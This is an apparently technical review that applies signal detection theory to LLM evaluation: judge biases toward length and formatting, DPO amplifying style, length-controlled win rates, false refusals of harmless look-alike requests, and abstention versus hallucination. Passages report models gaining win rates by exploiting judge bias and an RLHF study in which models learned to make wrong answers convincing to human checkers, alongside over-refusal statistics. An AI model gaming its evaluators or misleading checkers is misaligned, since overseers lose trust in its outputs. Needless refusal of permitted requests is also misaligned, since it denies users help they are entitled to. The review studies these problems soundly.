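Most developers judge a preference-trained model by the responses it writes. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline model's. The judge is sometimes a person but more often another language model. A win rate can rise because the responses are better, or because they have all shifted toward something the judge happens to like.

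### What a win rate measures

AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline respond to each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself scores 50%.

A simple model separates what goes into this number. Suppose that the difference in quality between the two responses varies normally across prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\mu$. The judge adds a fixed bonus $b$ for the tested model's style and makes random errors with a standard deviation of $s$. Then

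$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu + b}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

In this formula, $b$ is the judge's bias, and $s$ determines the judge's sensitivity. When $s$ is 1, a model wins 64% of the time if its responses are better by 0.5 on average, or if they are no better but have a style worth 0.5 to the judge. When $s$ is 3, the better model wins only 56% of the time. The formula doesn't include the tested model's d' and c, because a win rate doesn't provide separate hit and false-alarm rates for that model.

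Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how large $b$ can be even without any training. They told GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

### The judge's sensitivity and bias

To measure a judge's bias, an evaluator can show it pairs that differ only in style. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five models from 2024 and 2025. One set of pairs had the same content with and without Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists), and another paired a response with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The scores are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer response, minus the share in which it preferred the other one:

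| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the 57% could easily be due to chance.

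Soumik also tested sensitivity, using 25 pairs in which the shorter response was a cut-off copy of the longer one. All five judges picked the complete response at least 88% of the time. But a judge that always picked the longer response would score 100% on this test, so the result is weak evidence of sensitivity in the Gemini models and Llama. It is better evidence for Claude and GPT-4o, which did not favour length in the other pairs.

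### How preference training amplifies a difference in style

If a judge's bias also affects the labels on preference pairs, training can push the model toward that bias, beyond what the pairs contain. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses that differed in their number of bold section headings. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per response.

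| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |

SFT moved the model toward the three sections it was shown. DPO extrapolated from a one-section difference until the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The two control runs rule out a general effect of DPO. Geng and colleagues did not measure win rates here, but a judge that favors bold text would presumably have rewarded at least the early part of this change.

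In a second experiment with more realistic labels, Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. They labelled each pair in two ways, by always choosing the larger model's response and by following GPT-4o's preference. The labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs. After DPO, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote responses about 200 characters longer than the model trained on the size labels. It also did worse on length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Geng and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's preference for long responses. However, the larger Qwen model's responses were shorter on average, at 709 tokens against 777, so part of the difference may be because training on the size labels made responses shorter. The comparison doesn't show that either model wrote more than before training.

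### Better responses or a wider gap

DPO learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, so the gap in their quality might determine how much the model improves. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied this gap separately from response quality. They started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, scored UltraFeedback responses with a reward model, and built training sets with different combinations of quality and gap.

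| Change in the training pairs | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, similar gap | 7.1 to 8.7 points |
| Wider gap, chosen responses of roughly similar quality | 3.0 to 4.6 points |
| Wider gap, identical chosen responses | 0.8 to 1.4 points |

In the second row, the sets with wider gaps also had somewhat better chosen responses, which probably explains part of the gain. The third row removes this problem because only the rejected response changed, and little of the gain remains.

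Pan and colleagues also compared SFT on the best responses with a version of DPO that used the same responses as chosen and the model's own current output as rejected. On UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rate was 35.8% for SFT and 37.6% for DPO. On another dataset, the rates were 18.7% and 19.0%. SFT uses no rejected responses, so most of these gains did not require contrasting good responses with bad ones, as one would expect if training mainly moves the model's output toward the chosen responses. The reward model that defined quality may also favor some of the same styles as the judge, in which case the gains partly reflect a shift toward those styles.

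Geng and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Starting from the same Tülu checkpoint, DPO on the Qwen pairs with size labels raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.2% to 36.1%. The model that wrote the chosen responses scores only 17.8%, so imitation alone can't explain the gain. The two studies may still be compatible, because Geng and colleagues found that performance stopped improving once the quality gap exceeded about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. The smaller gaps in Pan and colleagues' data may already have been that wide, but this is hard to check because the studies measured quality on different scales.

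### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues designed the length-controlled win rate to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{s_\ell}\right) + \psi_m\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, $\theta_m$, is the general advantage of model $m$ over the baseline. In the second term, $\Delta\ell$ is the length of the model's response minus that of the baseline's, $s_\ell$ is the standard deviation of this difference, and $\phi_m$ is the effect of length for this model. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m$ measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison. The controlled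 win rate is calculated by setting only the second term to zero and averaging over the instructions.

If $\theta_m$ is −0.4, $\phi_m$ is 1 and the instruction term is zero, the model's predicted chance of winning is 59% on a prompt where its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the length term, the chance is 40%.

With this control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on user votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. For example, the win rate of one Mistral model trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses.

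The regression can separate length from quality only if the model's responses are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If training made every response longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the length term would be nearly constant, and the regression could not distinguish it from $\theta_m$. A weak penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ would then assign most of the effect to the model. Length control is therefore least reliable when the shift in length is perfectly uniform.

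The regression also leaves the judge's other preferences in place, including those for formatting and confident wording, unless the evaluator adds a term for each. If a model wins because its longer answers cover points that the baseline's answers omit, the regression may attribute the win to length and so remove a real difference in quality.

### Style control on human votes

The same method works for votes by people. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied it to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site where users compare anonymous models. They compared 116 finished models, not checkpoints before and after training. When they considered bold text alone, one standard deviation more of it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. When they also controlled for other formatting, length and features of the language, this fell to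 11%, which would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. Greater length was associated with 8% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 17%.

Although the effects on single votes were small, the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Comparison with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of capability, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the correlation between answer length and human rating across ten models was 0.78 without style control and 0.72 with it. Either the control missed part of the effect of length, or the better models write longer answers.

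### Whether RLHF made people accept more wrong answers

Human judges also have limited sensitivity, and training might exploit this. The best-known test is Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but correctness barely improved. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' false-alarm rates were:

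| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of single answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, preferences from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Only the second row is preference training in the strict sense, because the other rewards did not come from comparisons.

A rough calculation from the second row suggests that the evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to approve everything. Their approval rate rose by 9.4 points and their error rate by 7.4. If about half the answers were correct both times, approval of wrong answers must have risen by about 17 points and approval of correct ones by only about 2.

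Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. The training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the stories. The model could therefore learn little beyond how to sound right. In their own runs of the original setup, it ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which is an extreme response bias with almost no discrimination.

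When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain with the other two rewards. In a reply published with the critique, Wen's team argued that truncation is common in practice and that people with little time can't check long texts either. The false-alarm rates are still evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the reward model can tell which answers are right, but they are poor evidence of what RLHF normally does.

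### Changes that a win rate cannot register

A model's responses can also become more alike. *Alignment Imprint* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that post-training reduces the variety of words and meanings. It also shows that comparing a text's likelihood under a post-trained model and its pretrained version helps to identify AI-written text, so the shift is systematic enough to detect. This comparison measures the combined effect of SFT and preference training. A win rate based on one response per prompt misses a loss of variety, because it can't show whether ten users who ask for a short story would each get a good but nearly identical one.

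### When a uniform change is an improvement

A developer could fairly object that users may want longer or better-formatted responses, and that giving everyone more of what they want is a real improvement. That is true, but as with training A in the refusal example, it requires no gain in discrimination. Suppose, with invented figures, that some prompts need a detailed answer and others a brief one:

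| | Detailed answers where needed | Detailed answers where not needed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| After training | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

If three quarters of prompts need detail, the share of answers with the right amount of detail rises from 65% to 75%. An unbiased judge would notice the improvement, even though d' is unchanged. To find out whether training also improved discrimination, an evaluator has to label the prompts by whether they need detail and report the two rates separately.

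## Refusing and answering: what behaviour shows

Signal detection theory needs two rates, which can be measured from refusals as how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A win rate is only a single number. People can label requests as harmful or harmless in advance, and most refusals are easy to recognize.

The studies in this section compare prompts, inputs or finished models, and a few follow models through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. None tests a model just before and just after preference training, so they do not isolate what preference training changed. They still show what a moved threshold and a change in discrimination look like in practice.

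### What the benchmarks supply

Many refusal benchmarks contain only one class of request:

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct | Yes | None |
| HarmBench | 400 | None |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | None |
| OKTest | None | Ones that look harmful |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 that look harmful |
| OR-Bench | 655 | 1,319 that look harmful, in its hard set |
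| JailbreakBench | 100 | Harmless counterparts |
| Koala | None | Ordinary questions |

A refusal rate for one class fixes neither d' nor c, because each rate depends on both:

$$z(H) = \frac{d'}{2} - c, \qquad z(F) = -\frac{d'}{2} - c$$

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open models in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. Both refused 90.1% of OR-Bench's harmful requests. Qwen3-VL-2B also refused 40.0% of the harmless ones, which gives a d' of 1.53 and a c of −0.52. Muse-Glimmer-30B refused 63.5% of the harmless ones, which gives a lower d' of 0.94 and a lower c of −0.81.

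### Changing the system prompt

For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, published in November 2026, two researchers gave 13 finished models the same requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts came in eight families, each with a different priority:

- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking for clarification
- offering safe help
- relying on evidence
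- following higher-ranking instructions
- treating quoted text as data
- analysing harmful text without obeying it

Each prompt family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones stated when it applied, and the clearest ones added a fallback for uncertain cases.

A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged each response three times under differently worded instructions. It received only the response, not the request or the system prompt, and chose among six labels, including compliance, refusal, clarification and safe help. Its three judgments differed for about a quarter of responses, and further model judges decided those cases. A person who checked 105 responses agreed with the final label 69% of the time. Of the 21 responses that the person considered refusals, 18 had refusal as their final label.

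The researchers measured each factor's effect by partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors' contributions are set aside. They repeated the analysis on two smaller sets of data:

| Data | Prompt family, effect on c | Prompt family, effect on d' | Clarity, effect on c | Clarity, effect on d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.286 | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.014 |
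| Ten open models, 850 requests | 0.360 | 0.063 | 0.260 | 0.002 |
| All 13 models, same 28 requests | 0.215 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.013 |

The average c was 0.553 under prompts to answer and 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and it was lower under prompts to refuse for all 13 models. At a d' of 2.4, such a shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The largest reported difference in d' was between prompts to answer, at 2.46, and prompts to rely on evidence, at 2.25. This difference of 0.21 has less than half the effect on each rate's z-score that the difference in c has. Lowering c by 0.25 raises both z-scores by 0.25, while raising d' by 0.21 raises the z-score for unsafe requests by only about 0.1 and lowers the one for safe requests by the same amount.

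Models were also more ready to refuse when prompts were clearer. The average c fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback, with no significant change in d'. Clarity itself may not be the cause, because many of the fallbacks included an explicit instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests, even in the family that gave priority to answering.

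Differences between models were far larger than differences between prompts, with a partial eta squared above 0.9 for both measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average d', at 4.08, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 3.14. But these two and Claude Opus 5.5 were tested on only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest, while the ten open models were tested on 850 from XSTest and HarmBench. Only eight of the 28 requests that all models shared were unsafe, so a different response to one of them would change a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the frontier models rank, though the differences between prompts followed the same pattern in all three analyses.

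Counting only outright refusals as "yes" responses also loses information. About a third of all responses in the experiment were clarifying questions, which counted as non-refusals, as did responses that declined but offered a safe alternative. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests, and a new prompt turns a quarter of the refusals in each group into clarifying questions. The model gives no more harmful help than before, but its measured d' falls from 2.49 to 2.03 and its c rises from 0.40 to 0.76. This effect could partly explain why d' was slightly lower, at 2.28, under prompts to clarify.

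### Attaching a blank image

Zhang and colleagues changed the input instead of the instructions, sending OR-Bench requests to 17 open models that accept images, once as text alone and once with a plain white image attached. Five models also ran with their reasoning mode on, for 22 settings in total. The image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making models more ready to refuse in ten and less ready in seven. d' fell in eight settings and rose in three, and the interval for its change included zero in the other 11.

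| Model | Harmful refused, text to image | Harmless refused, text to image | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% to 92.5% | 4.5% to 15.6% | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8% to 29.3% | 20.9% to 4.8% | +0.85 | +0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% to 23.8% | 3.6% to 4.2% | +0.29 | −0.75 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7% to 71.0% | 22.9% to 3.0% | +0.95 | +0.36 |

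LLaVA and Pixtral both refused far fewer harmful requests with the image, so a test without harmless requests would have put them in the same category. But LLaVA's refusal threshold moved with almost no change in d', whereas Pixtral mainly became worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. Some of the smaller changes in d' may come from unequal variances, which make d' depend on the threshold.

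The image's content hardly mattered. Across the 22 settings, the shift from a photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the blank image. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two. In 19 settings the image came after the request. These models process input from left to right, so the image could not change how they processed the request itself, yet the threshold clearly moved in 14 of the 19.

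The direction of the image's effect seems to depend on training. The image made the Instruct edition of Qwen3-VL-8B more ready to refuse and the Thinking edition less ready, by about half a standard deviation each. Two differently fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B also moved in opposite directions. Anyone comparing two checkpoints of such a model should test each with and without an image, because a difference found with text alone may shrink or reverse when an image is added.

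### Predicting one's own refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, from April 2026, applies the same formulas to a different ability, predicting one's own refusals. Four finished models read 300 requests in three wordings each and predicted whether they would refuse. They then received each request again in a fresh conversation. The signal is the model's own later refusal, whether or not the request was harmful, and a "yes" response means the model predicted it would refuse.

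| Model | d' | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama's predictions separated its refusals from its answers about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did. But Llama was right much less often, because it predicted refusal for many requests that it went on to answer.

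Here d' measures how well a model predicts its own refusals, not how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused every request containing the word "kill" could predict its refusals perfectly, yet it would refuse to explain how to kill a Linux process. A model could also refuse exactly the right requests and still predict its refusals badly.

Sensitivity dropped for requests near a model's own boundary. GPT-5.2's d' was 1.78 among requests it nearly always answered and 0.51 among those it usually answered. With three wordings per request, "usually" generally means the model refused one of the three. It is hard to predict which of three similar wordings will lead to a refusal, even for a model with a good grasp of its general policy.

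The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. The main analysis counted partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's stayed at 79.7% because Llama rarely gave partial refusals.

### How training attaches refusal to surface cues

A lower threshold would make a model refuse more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, but so would training that teaches it to treat alarming words as evidence of harm. Suppose that the evidence is the sum of a request's harmful content and its surface cues, weighted by $w$, and that each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Then

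$$d' = \frac{m + w\,g}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}$$

where $m$ is how far apart the classes lie in harmful content and $g$ is how far apart they lie in surface cues. With $m$ at 2 and no weight on cues, d' is 2 on any test. If training raises $w$ to 1, d' rises to 2.83 on a test where harmful requests contain many more alarming words than harmless ones ($g = 2$). On a test with equally alarming harmless requests ($g = 0$), it falls to 1.41. The same training can therefore look like better discrimination on ordinary requests and worse discrimination on look-alikes.

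Results from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fit this account well. They took a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed and trained it to refuse by reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The harmless examples in the training data came either from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, or from harmful training requests that GPT-4o had rewritten to remove the harm. One such rewrite asks how to get documents out of an office filing cabinet legally. Applying the formula for d' to their refusal rates gives:

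| | Harmful refused (SORRY-Bench) | Look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | Ordinary questions refused (Koala) | d' with look-alikes | d' with ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 16.8% | 5.0% | −0.11 | 0.58 |
| Alpaca examples | 91.8% | 98.5% | 6.7% | −0.77 | 2.89 |
| Rewritten examples | 74.7% | 57.1% | 4.4% | 0.49 | 2.37 |

With Alpaca examples, the model became much better at separating harmful requests from ordinary questions but worse at separating them from harmless look-alikes. A lower threshold for refusing cannot explain this, because a uniform shift large enough to raise refusals of look-alikes from 16.8% to 98.5% would also have raised refusals of ordinary questions from 5% to about 93%. The rewritten examples improved discrimination on both tests, but the model refused fewer harmful requests. The negative discrimination values are partly due to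 OR-Bench's hard set, which was chosen to contain harmless requests that strong models tend to refuse. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by typical phrases, so they may have missed some.

A separate experiment with supervised fine-tuning tested the model on requests rewritten to remove the harm. The model refused 3.6% of these requests before training and 71% afterwards. When further rewriting removed most of the original details, the model refused 45%.

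Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation for this spread. A training step on one request also changes the model's response to another, and the change is larger the more similarly the two responses depend on the model's parameters. They measured this similarity during supervised fine-tuning. It stayed high between toxic prompts and look-alikes, so learning to refuse toxic prompts also made the model more likely to refuse look-alikes. To counter this, they add an earlier training stage that separates the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. They report fewer false refusals at a similar level of safety, but this stage used 250 look-alikes from XSTest, which is also one of their five tests of false refusal.

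In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to correct false refusals by training a model to shift its internal states by the same amount for every request. The model stopped giving coherent responses, so they adjusted the size of the shift for each request.

The wording of the refusals in the training data matters as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. In one version, each refusal opened with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave reasons. In another, it gave only the reasons. For Llama-3.1-8B, their rounded rates give:

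| Test sets | Refusals in training | Harmful refused | Look-alikes refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and XSTest | Stock sentence and reasons | 98% | 61% | 1.77 | −1.17 |
| AdvBench and XSTest | Reasons only | 98% | 29% | 2.61 | −0.75 |
| MaliciousInstruct and OKTest | Stock sentence and reasons | 98% | 59% | 1.83 | −1.14 |
| MaliciousInstruct and OKTest | Reasons only | 94% | 40% | 1.81 | −0.65 |

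Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals keep models from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The results on AdvBench and XSTest support this, but on the other two sets only the threshold for refusing moved. A fall in the hit rate from 98% to 94% is half a standard deviation on the z scale, which is enough to cancel the improvement on the harmless requests.

Their keyword experiment tests surface cues more directly. They added the stock sentence only to refusals of requests that contained one chosen word, then tested the model on 50 harmless requests for each of five words. When the chosen word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" requests, compared with 88% when no refusal had the stock sentence. Models trained with the sentence attached to other words still answered 88% to 90% of them. A lower threshold for refusing would have affected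 every word, not just the chosen one. The evidence is weaker for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 36% but also fell to 42% when the sentence was attached to any of the other words.

A test can also hold surface cues constant. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* asks models whether using a tool is wise. It pairs each tool with one situation it improves and one it makes worse, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A model that reacts only to the tool gives the same answer both times. Across 44 open models, sensitivity grew with size within most families, but size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, with the same number of parameters, had thresholds on opposite sides of neutral. A similar test for refusal would use pairs of requests that share the same alarming words and differ only in intent.

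### Answering or abstaining

The same reasoning applies when a model either answers a factual question or responds "I don't know". The signal is now a question the model can answer correctly, and "yes" means answering.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience that lets models abstain. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Gemini 4 Argon evidently guesses much less often than the other two, but that could be because it abstains mainly on questions it would get wrong or because it abstains readily on all questions.

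The hallucination rate is close to a false-alarm rate. To separate knowledge of one's limits from willingness to guess, an evaluator also needs the hit rate, meaning the share of questions the model knows that it chooses to answer. The normal test cannot supply this, because an abstention may hide a correct answer. The evaluator can estimate it by asking every question again and requiring an answer. In this invented example, two models have identical results on 100 questions when they are free to abstain:

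| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, abstained | 40, 10, 50 | 40, 10, 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 17% | 17% |
| Correct when required to answer | 60 | 42 |
| Known questions answered | 40 of 60 (67%) | 40 of 42 (95%) |
| Unknown questions answered | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 58 (17%) |
| d' | 1.1 | 2.6 |

Model Y is far better at recognizing what it knows, although no published figure would show this. Some of the forced answers will be lucky guesses, but asking each question several times in different words can reduce them.

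The hallucination rate means little by itself. In one Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose modestly. Greater caution alone would have reduced the number of correct answers or at best left it unchanged. Either the model became better at distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't, or it could answer more questions correctly and this made up for the answers lost to caution. The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't directly comparable, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

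Surface cues can impair abstention too. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, and varied how strongly a superficial feature predicted the answer in the training data. When the correlation was stronger, the models abstained less often on unfamiliar people and recalled fewer facts about familiar ones. Larger models did no better. A greater tendency to guess would explain the lower abstention rate but not the poorer recall.

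## Experiments that try to move the criterion alone

Splitting a score into sensitivity and criterion is most useful if the two can change independently. With human observers, experimenters check this by changing the rewards. Listeners who earn money for every tone they detect answer "yes" more often but hear no better, so c falls while d' stays the same. If the theory fits language models, some intervention should also move their criterion without changing their sensitivity. In *Represented but misread*, telling models how common AI-written texts are mainly moved the criterion, though d' also changed reliably in 28 of 72 comparisons. Other researchers have tried sampling temperature, changes to internal activations, distillation and supervised fine-tuning. None of these interventions is preference training, so the results show which changes are possible, but not which preference training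 causes.

### Temperature

Before a model draws its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The temperature $T$ divides all the logits before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If only two tokens are possible, with logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. Temperature changes how logits become responses without changing the logits, so it looks like a way to move the criterion alone.

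In March 2026, Cacioli tested whether changing the temperature moves the criterion alone. Three models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. The evidence was again the average log-likelihood per token. A pure criterion shift would have left the AUC constant, but the AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 in the six combinations of model and dataset. For the pretrained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 and the criterion c from −2.51 to −1.43, while accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

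The comparison with human listeners fails because temperature changes the answers being judged right or wrong, whereas a reward doesn't change the tones listeners hear. At a high temperature, the model more often generates answers to which it assigns a lower probability, so the evaluator is comparing a different set of right and wrong answers. The evaluator also sets fixed cut-offs on the log-likelihood, rather than the model applying its own threshold, and c rises because fewer answers pass them.

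Cacioli avoided the problem in a side experiment by measuring the likelihoods of fixed texts. Correct answers from the answer key scored about the same as the model's own wrong answers ($d_a$ of about 0), but higher than randomly chosen wrong answers ($d_a$ between 1.7 and 3.4). The likelihood therefore carries information about correctness, but it also reflects how closely a text matches what the model would have written.

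Part of the rise in AUC may come from the way the log-likelihoods were binned. Cacioli sorted them into 20 bins of equal width and counted answers in the same bin as ties. At low temperatures the log-likelihoods lie closer together, so more answers share a bin and the AUC comes out too low. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which reuses the same answers and adds a fourth model, uses bins with equal numbers of answers. With the original scoring, it reports an AUC of 0.86 for Mistral-7B-Instruct at the standard temperature of 1, compared with 0.71 in the March study. It found that between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the likelihood's information about correctness hardly changed in three of the four models but clearly increased in the pretrained Llama as accuracy fell.

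### Corrected scores and unequal variance

The July 2026 version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* also corrects the scoring. The automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models wrote longer answers. Cacioli had assumed that the scorer's misses, 30.1% of correct answers, affected all conditions equally. Better scoring raised Mistral's accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered its AUC to 0.79, below the 0.83 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama therefore probably discriminates better, although the March study had ranked Mistral first. Even now, about 18% of the answers the scorer rejects are correct, and this share differs between models.

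The finding that every z-ROC slope lies below 1 has not held up either. These are the slopes on TriviaQA at the standard temperature:

| Model | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, pretrained | 0.78 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | – | 1.01 |

A slope above 1 means the evidence varies more for wrong answers than for right ones. The new scoring explains little of the change, since the slopes in the second column were already within 0.05 of these values under the old scoring. The bins probably matter more. In the March study, fitting the two distributions directly gave a ratio of 1.17 for the pretrained Llama, which contradicted the study's own slope of 0.78.

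In both columns the post-trained Llama has a lower slope than the pretrained one. Cacioli found that the two models differed by 0.06 in $d_a$ but by 0.48 in c, and concluded that instruction tuning mainly changes how a model responds. However, this c describes where the likelihoods of the model's answers fall relative to the evaluator's cut-offs, not a decision by the model.

### Evidence computed by rule

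A cleaner test needs cases that stay the same during the intervention and an evidence scale that doesn't come from the model. In October 2026, the researchers behind *Sensitivity or Criterion?* built such a test, called FLIPACT, from their questions about whether using a tool is wise. The questions come in sets of four that combine two tools with two situations:

| | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
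|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (2 steps too dry) | Yes, +2 | No, −3 |
| Dangerously wet room (3 steps too wet) | No, −2 | Yes, +3 |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do, and only the situation determines whether a given tool is right. The numbers are evidence scores, which measure how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal:

$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + e|$$

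Here $v$ is the signed distance from normal and $e$ is the tool's effect. The correct answer is Yes if the score is above zero. An ice bath ($e = -2$) leaves a slightly hot person ($v = 1$) just as far from normal, but cold, so the score is 0 and the answer is No.

Two language models supplied the tools' properties, and the rule computed the answers to all 1,880 questions, half of which are Yes. A simple classifier that saw only the wording did no better than chance on new situations and tools, with an AUC of 0.498. A language model from another family chose the same size for a tool's effect in only two thirds of 150 checks, though it was never more than one step off. Simulated errors at this rate made models look more willing to act, so they cannot explain the reluctance most models showed. The researchers didn't test any people, so "reluctant" here means reluctant by the rule's standard.

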